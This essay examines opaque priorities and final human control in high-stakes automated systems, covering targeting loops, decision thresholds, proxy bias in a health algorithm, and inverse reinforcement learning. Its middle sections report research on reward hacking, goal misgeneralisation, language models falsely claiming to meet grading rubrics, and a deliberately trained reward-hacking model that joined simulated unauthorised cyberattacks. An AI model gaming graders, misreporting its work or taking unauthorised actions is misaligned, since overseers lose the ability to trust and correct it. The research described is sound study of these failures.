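# Opaque machine priorities and who makes the final decision in high-stakes automated systems

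## The question and its terms

Automated decision systems score people, objects or events, and then either recommend what to do or act on the score directly. Armies use them to find targets, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to read X-rays, and welfare offices to look for fraud. High-stakes uses, where a mistake can kill someone or send them to prison, raise the questions of whether the people responsible can tell what the system gives weight to, and whether a person or the machine should make the final decision. These questions are hard to settle separately, because a person who cannot tell what a recommendation is based on has little basis for rejecting it, and a machine that acts alone needs to have the right priorities.

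### A screening system and its four steps

In an invented example, a military screening system monitors 1,000 contacts a day, which can be aircraft, boats, vehicles or anything else its sensors pick up. Ten of them are hostile. The system scores every contact and lists the 50 highest for action, including eight of the ten hostile ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 8 | 42 | 50 |
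| Not on the list | 2 | 948 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The system finds 80% of the hostile contacts and wrongly lists only about 4% of the harmless ones. But 42 of the 50 entries on its list are mistakes, because hostile contacts are so rare that even a small error rate among the 990 harmless ones produces more wrong entries than correct ones.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each step to a different degree. In the screening case, radar and cameras gather the tracks, and software compares and ranks them. A rule then cuts the ranking off at 50 and attaches a proposed response, such as an interception, to each entry. The final step is to carry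 out the response. Suppose an officer must approve each interception. She controls the fourth step, but the machine has already completed the other three. Even with perfect judgement, she would reject all 42 harmless entries but still miss two enemies, because they were not on her list.

One such arrangement is the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps frontline operators identify and strike targets through approvals up the chain of command, according to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a general trend in which AI moves sensing, targeting and parts of the judgement deeper into the system, which reorganises the human's work without abolishing it. For example, an officer who used to watch the sky now reads a list.

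A conscientious human who gives final approval can still miss an error made in an earlier step. The essay *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means* describes a strike on a school during a recent US campaign. A preliminary military investigation concluded that the strike relied on outdated intelligence, which did not show that the building had long been in civilian use, although publicly available satellite imagery would have shown a sports field next door. The US commander has confirmed that AI tools processed intelligence in that campaign. The case shows how much can be wrong before anyone approves a strike, but it does not establish that an AI tool picked out the school, and outdated files misled targeters long before AI existed.

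An optimiser is a system that searches for or learns the actions that score best on some measure. Its objective is the measure its designers wrote down, which here might be to fit as many hostile contacts as possible into 50 places. A system's priorities are the trade-offs it makes in practice, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The screening system might catch fast aircraft reliably and let slow boats through, though nobody decided that boats matter less. The limit of 50 also sets a trade-off between enemies missed and bystanders put at risk. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot tell what it is prioritising or why. Opacity depends on the people as well as the software, since an engineer may understand a score that the officer who has to act on it does not.

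The final decision is the last step at which an action can still be stopped or changed before it takes effect. If nobody can recall the interceptor, the final decision is made at launch, regardless of what the organisation chart shows. A veto is the power to stop a proposed action but not to propose another, and this is the power the officer has. The agenda is the ordered set of cases and options that a system puts before people, which for the officer is the list of 50. The software is a decision-support system as long as it stops at the list and leaves the formal decision to her. If it is connected to a launcher that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, the result is an autonomous weapon.

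### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, officials and engineers usually describe the officer's place in terms of a "loop", the cycle from observation to action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the common definitions for weapons, which come from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, a weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

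In practice, the two arrangements differ when the officer does nothing, perhaps because someone has called her away. The system then acts against no one on the list if she is in the loop, but against all 50, including the 42 harmless contacts, if she is on the loop. The list is the same in both arrangements and would be the same with no officer at all.

The vocabulary of the "loop" goes back at least to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2026 it had drawn much hostility. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to abandon it, partly because a person's place in the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Experts disagree in the same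 way about weapons. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The legal scholar James Baker holds that a human is always in it, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. The label settles very little if the same system can be described as having a human both in the loop and out of it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) instead describes a spectrum of increasing autonomy, which at least reflects the difficulty of classifying these systems.

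More damaging, to my mind's eye of any working officer, is that the labels set no standard for what the human does.

A person who isn't paying attention still counts as a "human in the loop". DiNapoli gives the example of the Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has only a brief window before the gun fires hundreds of rounds. He also draws on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who counted nine different roles that the label covers, from correcting the machine's errors to being a "warm body" whose job someone wished to preserve.

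A system can also keep its label while the human's role in it changes. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue that people who face more machine recommendations than they can handle will start to bundle them. They infer this from the psychology of overload and reports of recent wars, but did not test it. An officer who approves the whole list of 50 with one signature is formally in the loop, but is at best on the loop for any single contact.

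DiNapoli also objects that the loop draws attention to whoever stands at the end of the process and away from those who built it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli would judge the whole system of people and machines by "meaningful human control", the standard that people must understand a system well enough, and have enough time and power over it, for its acts to count as theirs.

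Not everyone agrees that the old phrase has become empty. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out that in US practice analysts verify intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders decide. It adds that the Army's targeting manual makes commanders the final approval authority. This is good evidence of who holds the authority, but the critics are asking what that person can see and has time to check, which cannot be determined from a manual. The three positions are still useful for describing what happens by default, as long as nobody treats them as a measure of how good the human check is.

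### Wiener's warning

The worry behind this question dates back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an essay by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener and his colleagues had developed cybernetics, the science of feedback systems, while working on an anti-aircraft cannon during the Second World War, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. In the essay, Wiener attacked the comfortable belief of his day that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, so people can always step in and change its course.

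Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically reviews its record of games won and lost and changes the weights. After 10 to 20 hours, Wiener reported, the checkers machine could beat the person who had programmed it. By then the programmer no longer had an effective grasp of how the machine reached its moves, or of what Wiener called its "real tactical intentions". He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but the machine might finish its task before they do.

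Wiener concluded from this that a switch is not enough. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. The screening officer is in much the same state if she has a working veto but does not know which 42 entries are wrong.

Wiener expected learning machines to take part in a future push-button war. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars of this kind to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that when an action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

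The condition in that sentence matters because somebody can notice and correct a wrong purpose when a process is slow and reversible. Wiener's evidence was slight. He relied on a checkers program, a few folk tales and an imaginary bottle factory that ruins its owner by overproduction, none of which shows how often such failures happen. His argument is still a reason to discuss opacity and the final decision together, since a person needs both power and information to stop a machine in time.

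AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, inherited largely the same problem. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, remarks on the overlap between Wiener's essay and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. Alignment researchers have added a difficulty. Wiener wrote of a purpose that people put into the machine, but developers now commonly write down an objective and train a system on it, and the training may instil a different aim. In one form of this, called goal misgeneralisation, a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, an aim that only coincided with the intended one during training. A system can therefore have the wrong priorities even when its designer chose the right objective. Researchers also ask whether people could still interrupt a very capable system,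 a question Wiener touched on when he remarked that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

### Who should have the last word

The main argument for leaving final decisions to humans is that someone must be answerable for them. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross, whom DiNapoli quotes, said that humans apply the law and are obliged to respect it, so decisions to kill, injure and destroy must stay with them. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is accountable for it and has had time to deliberate. Holland Michel (2026) likewise argues in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that the laws of war require an active and engaged mind. On this view, a machine should not decide who dies even if its record is better than any officer's. Another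 argument is practical. While nobody can be certain what an opaque system is prioritising, the final decision is the last chance to catch a wrong purpose, and a person may know things the system does not. An officer who recognises one of the 42 as a fishing boat making for harbour can spare it without understanding the software.

The case for letting machines make the final decision starts from a trade-off that every system faces between missing enemies and harming bystanders. In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, Michael Santoro argues that commanders and governments should settle this trade-off in advance, as doctrine, and apply it consistently, because individual operators' choices vary with their fatigue and fear. He answers the objection that people read context in ways no model can by arguing that any cues systematic enough to guide a person could, in principle,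 be built into a model. If a situation is too novel for a model with extensive data behind it, he sees little reason to expect one person under extreme pressure to do better. He would keep people in charge of the design and have them watch for systemic breakdown, but would not rely on them to overrule individual decisions.

Delay adds to the argument. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* cites an industry tracker in which the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first observed exploitation fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026. A defender who sends every repair to a human reviewer may lose the network while waiting for approval. If the reviewer cannot verify what the machine has done, the delay adds no safety. On average, an officer who strikes out half the list at random spares 21 harmless contacts but also lets four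 enemies through.

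## How a machine acquires priorities

### The threshold

The simplest place to find a priority is the cut-off that turns a score into an action. Suppose the screening system estimates, for each contact, a probability p that it is hostile. Let c be the harm of a false alarm, which here means acting against a harmless contact, and let m be the harm of a miss. Acting does harm only if the contact is harmless, so the expected harm of acting is (1 − p)c. Holding back does harm only if the contact is hostile, so the expected harm of holding back is pm. Acting is the better choice when

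pm > (1 − p)c

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(c + m) > c, and therefore

p > c / (c + m)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also cause harm. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The formula can also be used to infer the ratio of m to c from a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 implies that m is nine times c. If the contact that only just makes the officer's list has a 10% chance of being hostile, the system is treating missing one enemy as equally bad as attacking nine harmless contacts. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) draws the same inference about patients. A man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20%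 considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

The ratio determines whether the list of 50 is worth acting on. Acting on the whole list produces 42 false alarms and two misses, while acting against nobody produces ten misses. The table shows the total harm, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| One miss counts as | Matching threshold | Harm from acting on the list | Harm from acting against nobody |
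|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.5 | 44 | 10 |
| 4 false alarms | 0.2 | 50 | 40 |
| 9 false alarms | 0.1 | 60 | 90 |

Using the list does less harm than doing nothing only if a miss is more than 5.25 times as bad as a false alarm. No amount of radar data can establish whether a miss is that much worse.

Whoever set the threshold also set this exchange rate, perhaps unknowingly. This can happen when someone keeps the software's default settings. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. It can also happen when staffing determines the length of the list. If the limit is 50 because an officer can review 50 entries in a shift, the last entry is more likely to be hostile on a day with many hostile contacts than on a quiet day, so the exchange rate changes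 even though nobody has changed a setting. The scores may also be inaccurate. If only 3% of the contacts that score 0.1 turn out to be hostile, the system is actually accepting about 32 false alarms to avoid one miss.

Philadelphia's probation department deliberately chose how its risk tool should weigh two kinds of error. Criminologists from the University of Pennsylvania built the tool to sort people starting probation by their risk of committing a serious crime within two years, so that officers could spend more time on the riskiest. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), officials decided that wrongly classing a dangerous person as lower-risk was 2.6 times as bad as supervising a harmless person too closely. In a simple choice between acting and not acting, that ratio means acting when the risk exceeds about 28%. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the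 criminologists, insisted that statisticians should not make this choice, because the agency's leaders have to live with the errors.

An earlier Philadelphia tool, which forecast murder and attempted murder, shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for deciding which errors are worse. Prosecutors charged only a little over 1% of the people in the data with either crime, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right almost 99% of the time. A conventional statistical model came close to that, correctly classifying 99% of the people who were not later charged and less than 1% of those who were, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*. The department considered a death worse than unneeded supervision and accepted more false alarms. With that preference built in, a machine-learning model identified 43% of the future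 cases and correctly cleared 93% of the other people. The two models also used different methods, so the preference does not explain the whole difference. Among 10,000 people with 100 future cases, the second model would find 43 and wrongly flag about 690 people. Those flagged received closer supervision and extra services; so many false alarms would be much harder to defend if a flag led to prison.

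### The proxy

A carefully chosen threshold helps little if the score measures the wrong thing. Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with it.

American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind. Outside researchers seldom learn what a commercial system optimises, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and the patients' later outcomes. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients whom a large academic hospital had treated between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the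 programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, although the algorithm did not use race as an input. Its objective was to predict the cost of each patient's care, which it did about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Lower spending led to lower scores, so predicting cost more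 accurately made the algorithm understate Black patients' needs more.

To estimate the damage, the team ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The Black share of the automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained new algorithms on the same data by the same method, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The health-based algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by cost.

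This is strong evidence that the target caused much of the disparity, because the new algorithms differed in little else. But the evidence comes from one hospital, and a count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor also get fewer diagnoses. Cost was an understandable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs precisely, and much of the industry used the same target.

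Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but this made little difference to the proportion of Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores and 29.2% in one that picked those with the worst predicted health.

### Reward and what training instils

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions with high rewards more likely. The reward is a proxy for the designers' objective, and it can be a bad one. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes a boat-racing game in which the player collected rewards at checkpoints. The trained system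 never finished the race because it scored more by endlessly circling the same checkpoints.

A better reward would have corrected the boat's behaviour, but goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right. A system that hacks its reward scores well on the designers' measure, while one with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on it once conditions change.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well a trained system handles levels not used in training. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

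In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on video game levels with a coin at the right-hand end until it reached the coin reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Going right and going for the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not have learned from the reward which of them its designers wanted.

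An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its raw success rate is a misleading measure of its interest in coins. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper plausibly attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

To test whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be, Langosco's team also made the wall passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. Training had therefore given the actor the aim of moving right and the critic the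 aim of reaching the wall, instead of the aim of getting the coin.

In another of the team's games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and when the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to gather keys it had no use for before opening the last chests.

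More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But designers can only vary the coin's position if they realise that position matters. If every hostile contact in the screening system's training exercises happened to be fast, the system could learn to detect speed rather than hostility, and its designers might not find out until a slow boat attacked.

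### Evidence from large models

Developers also use reinforcement learning on large language models, with rewards from human raters, other models or automatic checkers. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), argues that this training has to compress rich human values into a single number or a pass-fail verdict. It also argues that reward hacking is no longer a collection of isolated bugs, because these models can reason about how they are evaluated.

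Rewarding a model for the wrong thing can make it worse at the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a model whenever an imperfect automatic checker accepted its answer. Over a short training run, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five repetitions. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so the experiment shows that reward can amplify an existing exploit but provides little evidence of how often training would produce a new one.

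A language model used as a grader can also be fooled. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a grader scored answers to science questions against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. One of the trained models increasingly wrote that its answer met the requirements without supplying the required content. By training step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the researchers had the same grader rescore those answers and give no credit for such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a second model, which was prepared differently before reinforcement learning, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Reward hacking on this scale is therefore avoidable, at least in this setting, but both models looked successful on the original scores.

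These results could still reflect a few narrow tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested for something broader by training models on documents about what a grader or some other authority preferred, then measuring how far their behaviour shifted. Models that had previously learned to hack rewards shifted more towards the grader's preferences than the original models did. The documents never mentioned the particular exploits from the earlier training, which suggests that the models had learned a general tendency to satisfy whatever grades them. The effect was much larger in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5, the other model tested.

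Reward hacking learned in training is close to goal misgeneralisation, and it may have consequences far from the original tasks. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes Hacker-Opus, a model deliberately trained to hack rewards. The model was then tested in simulations of recent incidents in which AI agents had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. It took part in the attacks in every simulation, and in one it attacked a simulated Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get an answer key. The version without the reward-hacking training never made an unauthorised attack. The post tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. Because Hacker-Opus was built to misbehave, the experiment can show that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but it leaves open whether this happened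 in the real incidents.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its priorities come from several sources.

Pretraining is the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. The training objective doesn't specify any values, but the text still influences how the model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but didn't demonstrate it. The models then hacked rewards more or less often, depending on the documents. The team describes the work as preliminary. If the result holds up, articles about how AI systems behave can influence the behavior of models trained on them.

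Developers then fine-tune the model with examples of good answers and the kinds of reward described above. Many also write principles in a document they call a constitution or a model specification. In a method called constitutional AI, the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and the developers train it on the revisions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the model learns which revisions count as compliant, which is different from learning what the principles mean. It adds that a constitution containing both "be helpful" and "be harmless" states a conflict without resolving it.

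The second complaint is hasty, because a constitution can also include rules about which principle takes priority. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) introduces several constitutions of this kind for its experiments. One has six principles (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy and fairness) and five priority rules, including one on harmlessness against helpfulness. But six principles can conflict in 15 pairs, so five rules leave ten pairs without a rule of their own, including honesty against privacy. A longer version has ten principles, which make 45 pairs, and twelve priority rules. Writers can keep adding rules, but the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of principles, and a rule for each pair would still not specify how much of one value to give up for a little of another.

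*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) shows how much model specifications leave open. Its researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values and gave them to a range of models. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The researchers linked the cases of high disagreement to problems in OpenAI's specification, including principles that contradict each other in particular situations. Some disagreement is to be expected, since companies want different things from their models and the researchers designed the requests to be difficult.

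The last two sources are added when somebody uses the agent. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the organisation that deploys the model, and the task is whatever the user asks for. Suppose an agent compiled the officer's list. Its pretraining text might contain many more reports of attacks by aircraft than by boats. During fine-tuning, raters might have preferred confident answers. The developer's principles might require it to protect civilians, the navy's system prompt might forbid it to let any enemy through, and the officer might ask for exactly 50 names. Someone could read all the written instructions and still not know whether the agent would rank a doubtful fishing boat 50th or 51st.

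No single document records a model's priorities, because they depend on how the model weighs these influences against each other in a given case. Some of the influences, such as the pretraining text and the raters' tastes, were never instructions. A developer can write that the system prompt outranks the user, or that safety outranks both, but the model has to learn that ordering from examples and may apply it differently in a case the examples did not cover.

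### Unread and unwritten priorities

Some priorities are written down but nobody reads them. The health algorithm's cost target was in its design, and a default threshold of 0.5 is visible in the software. The effects of such choices may not be obvious, as with the disparity between Black and White patients, but an analyst who knows the objective and has the right data can calculate them. An organisation can demand to see these choices and require a named official to approve them, much as Philadelphia's probation department chose its own ratio before the tool was built.

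Other priorities were never written down. CoinRun's designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, and a reviewer who checked every line of their code would have found the correct objective and approved it. The agent's priority of going right existed only in the numbers that training had adjusted, so the people responsible could learn of it only by examining those numbers or watching what the agent did.

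## Why behaviour does not reveal priorities

### Inferring a reward from actions

The obvious way to learn a system's unwritten priorities is to watch what it does. Economists likewise conclude that a shopper who buys tea when coffee is the same price prefers tea. Most such work looks at single choices, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out, but inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to long sequences of actions. It starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour.

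Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards would make an observed policy the best one available. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the system can be in. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so a reward t steps away is worth γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The policy is optimal if no other action in any state would lead to a higher expected total. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this condition, for every alternative action a, as

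(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, Pₐ holds them under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state. The condition therefore requires the observed policy to lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those action a leads to.

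Suppose a patrol drone can fly between post A and post B and always goes to A. The inequalities then reduce to R(A) ≥ R(B). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do 5 and 4. So do 0 and 0, since a drone that gains nothing at either post could still always go to A. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. They offered this as a heuristic for settling on one answer, and the drone's actual reward may be different.

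### Differences that do not matter

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to the reward in every state, changes the numbers without changing what the system should do. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for every move from a state s to the next state s′:

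γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. Discounting shrinks the last term towards zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The system cannot change the state it started in, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

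If an engineer gives a checkpoint between the two posts a potential of 5, the drone gains 5γ for arriving there and loses 5 for leaving one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 5γ, so the two cancel. Anyone reading the reward would think the drone valued the checkpoint, but it has no reason to make a detour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell, proves that shaping and rescaling are the only changes of this kind that are safe in every environment. The racing boat that circled its checkpoints received a bonus that no later loss cancelled.

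### The drone and the light

Now suppose post A has the only floodlight, and the drone flies to A every night for a year. It might be rewarded for being at A or for being in the light. B was always dark, so both rewards give the same score to everything the drone did and everything it could have done instead. Watching it for another year under the same conditions would not show which reward it has.

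| Position of the light | Drone that guards A | Drone that seeks light |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | Flies to A | Flies to A |
| Post B | Flies to A | Flies to B |

This ambiguity is dangerous because the two rewards lead to different behaviour as soon as somebody moves the light. Goal misgeneralisation works the same way, as with the agent that ran right instead of going for the coin. The drone's record is perfect under either reward until the night it leaves A unguarded. An intruder who guessed which reward the drone had could use a lamp to make it leave.

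### Agents that may be irrational

So far the drone has been good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

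(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A drone whose goal is to be at A and that plans perfectly acts exactly like a drone whose goal is to be anywhere but A and that always picks the worst option for achieving that goal. Moving the light cannot show which drone is which, because they act the same way in every environment.

Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the second drone, though most people would dismiss it as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are even simpler. One is that the drone has no goals and merely follows its policy. Another is that its reward is 1 for whatever it does.

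A sensible account of a person, by contrast, has to describe her mistakes, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate, and why it sways her less over wine. That takes a longer program, so a rule that favours short programs would favour the useless explanations. This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that human judgements about rationality vary and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of it. Program length also depends on the programming language. The sign-flip argument is more robust because it requires only a language in which negation is short.

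Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that learn what humans want, but people who watch machines face a milder version of the same difficulty. Suppose the drone stays at A while someone climbs the fence at B. It may give B little weight, or its camera may not detect the climber. The flight record would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the drone needs a new reward or a new camera.

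### What better evidence recovers

Moving the light would settle the first drone case, and Amin and Singh generalise this remedy by letting the observer choose the environments and watch the agent in each. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to a less rewarding square if that square is at most 4 steps away and the best square is at least 11 steps away. Choices like this show how much more the agent values one thing than another.

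Suppose the drone's reward is g for guarding A and l for being in the light, and the drone discounts future rewards by 10% a minute. If it is indifferent between A, 11 minutes away, and a lit post 4 minutes away, then 0.9¹¹g = 0.9⁴l, so l is about 0.48g.

Amin and Singh need very few experiments when they have complete control of the environment. They offer the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and find the worst state the same way. They then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about 20 experiments would be enough.

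They concede that such control is unrealistic, so they also tested mazes in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average, while using a series of well-chosen mazes gave better results. All of this work assumes that the agent acts optimally, so it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

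Richer data can help too. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what various kinds of data cannot determine about rewards, even in unlimited supply. One kind is a person's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. If she always picks the better clip, her choices reveal little more than how she ranks them. If she makes more mistakes when the clips are close in value, and the observer knows the exact pattern, her error rate shows how far apart they are. Her choices then determine the reward of every move that is possible in that environment. An imperfect judge can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, but Skalse and colleagues think the observer is unlikely to have the right model of her mistakes in practice.

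Combining different kinds of data narrows down a system's possible priorities when each kind resolves an ambiguity the other leaves. But most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, and these can matter after even a small change to that environment.

Suppose the drone's flight to A is equally likely to end on the roof or the ground. A reward of 1 for either landing averages 1, and so does a reward of 101 for the roof and −99 for the ground. If the wind changes and 90% of flights end on the roof, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 81. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when a reward depends on an action's outcome, many common kinds of data place no limit on what the learned reward implies for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed.

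One reply to the claim that behaviour does not reveal priorities is that nobody needs to know the exact reward if all the remaining candidates lead to the same decision. If a drone will only ever patrol the same posts in the same light, its exact reward can safely remain unknown. This reply is good for a warehouse robot but weaker for a military screening system, because opponents have strong reasons to change the conditions.

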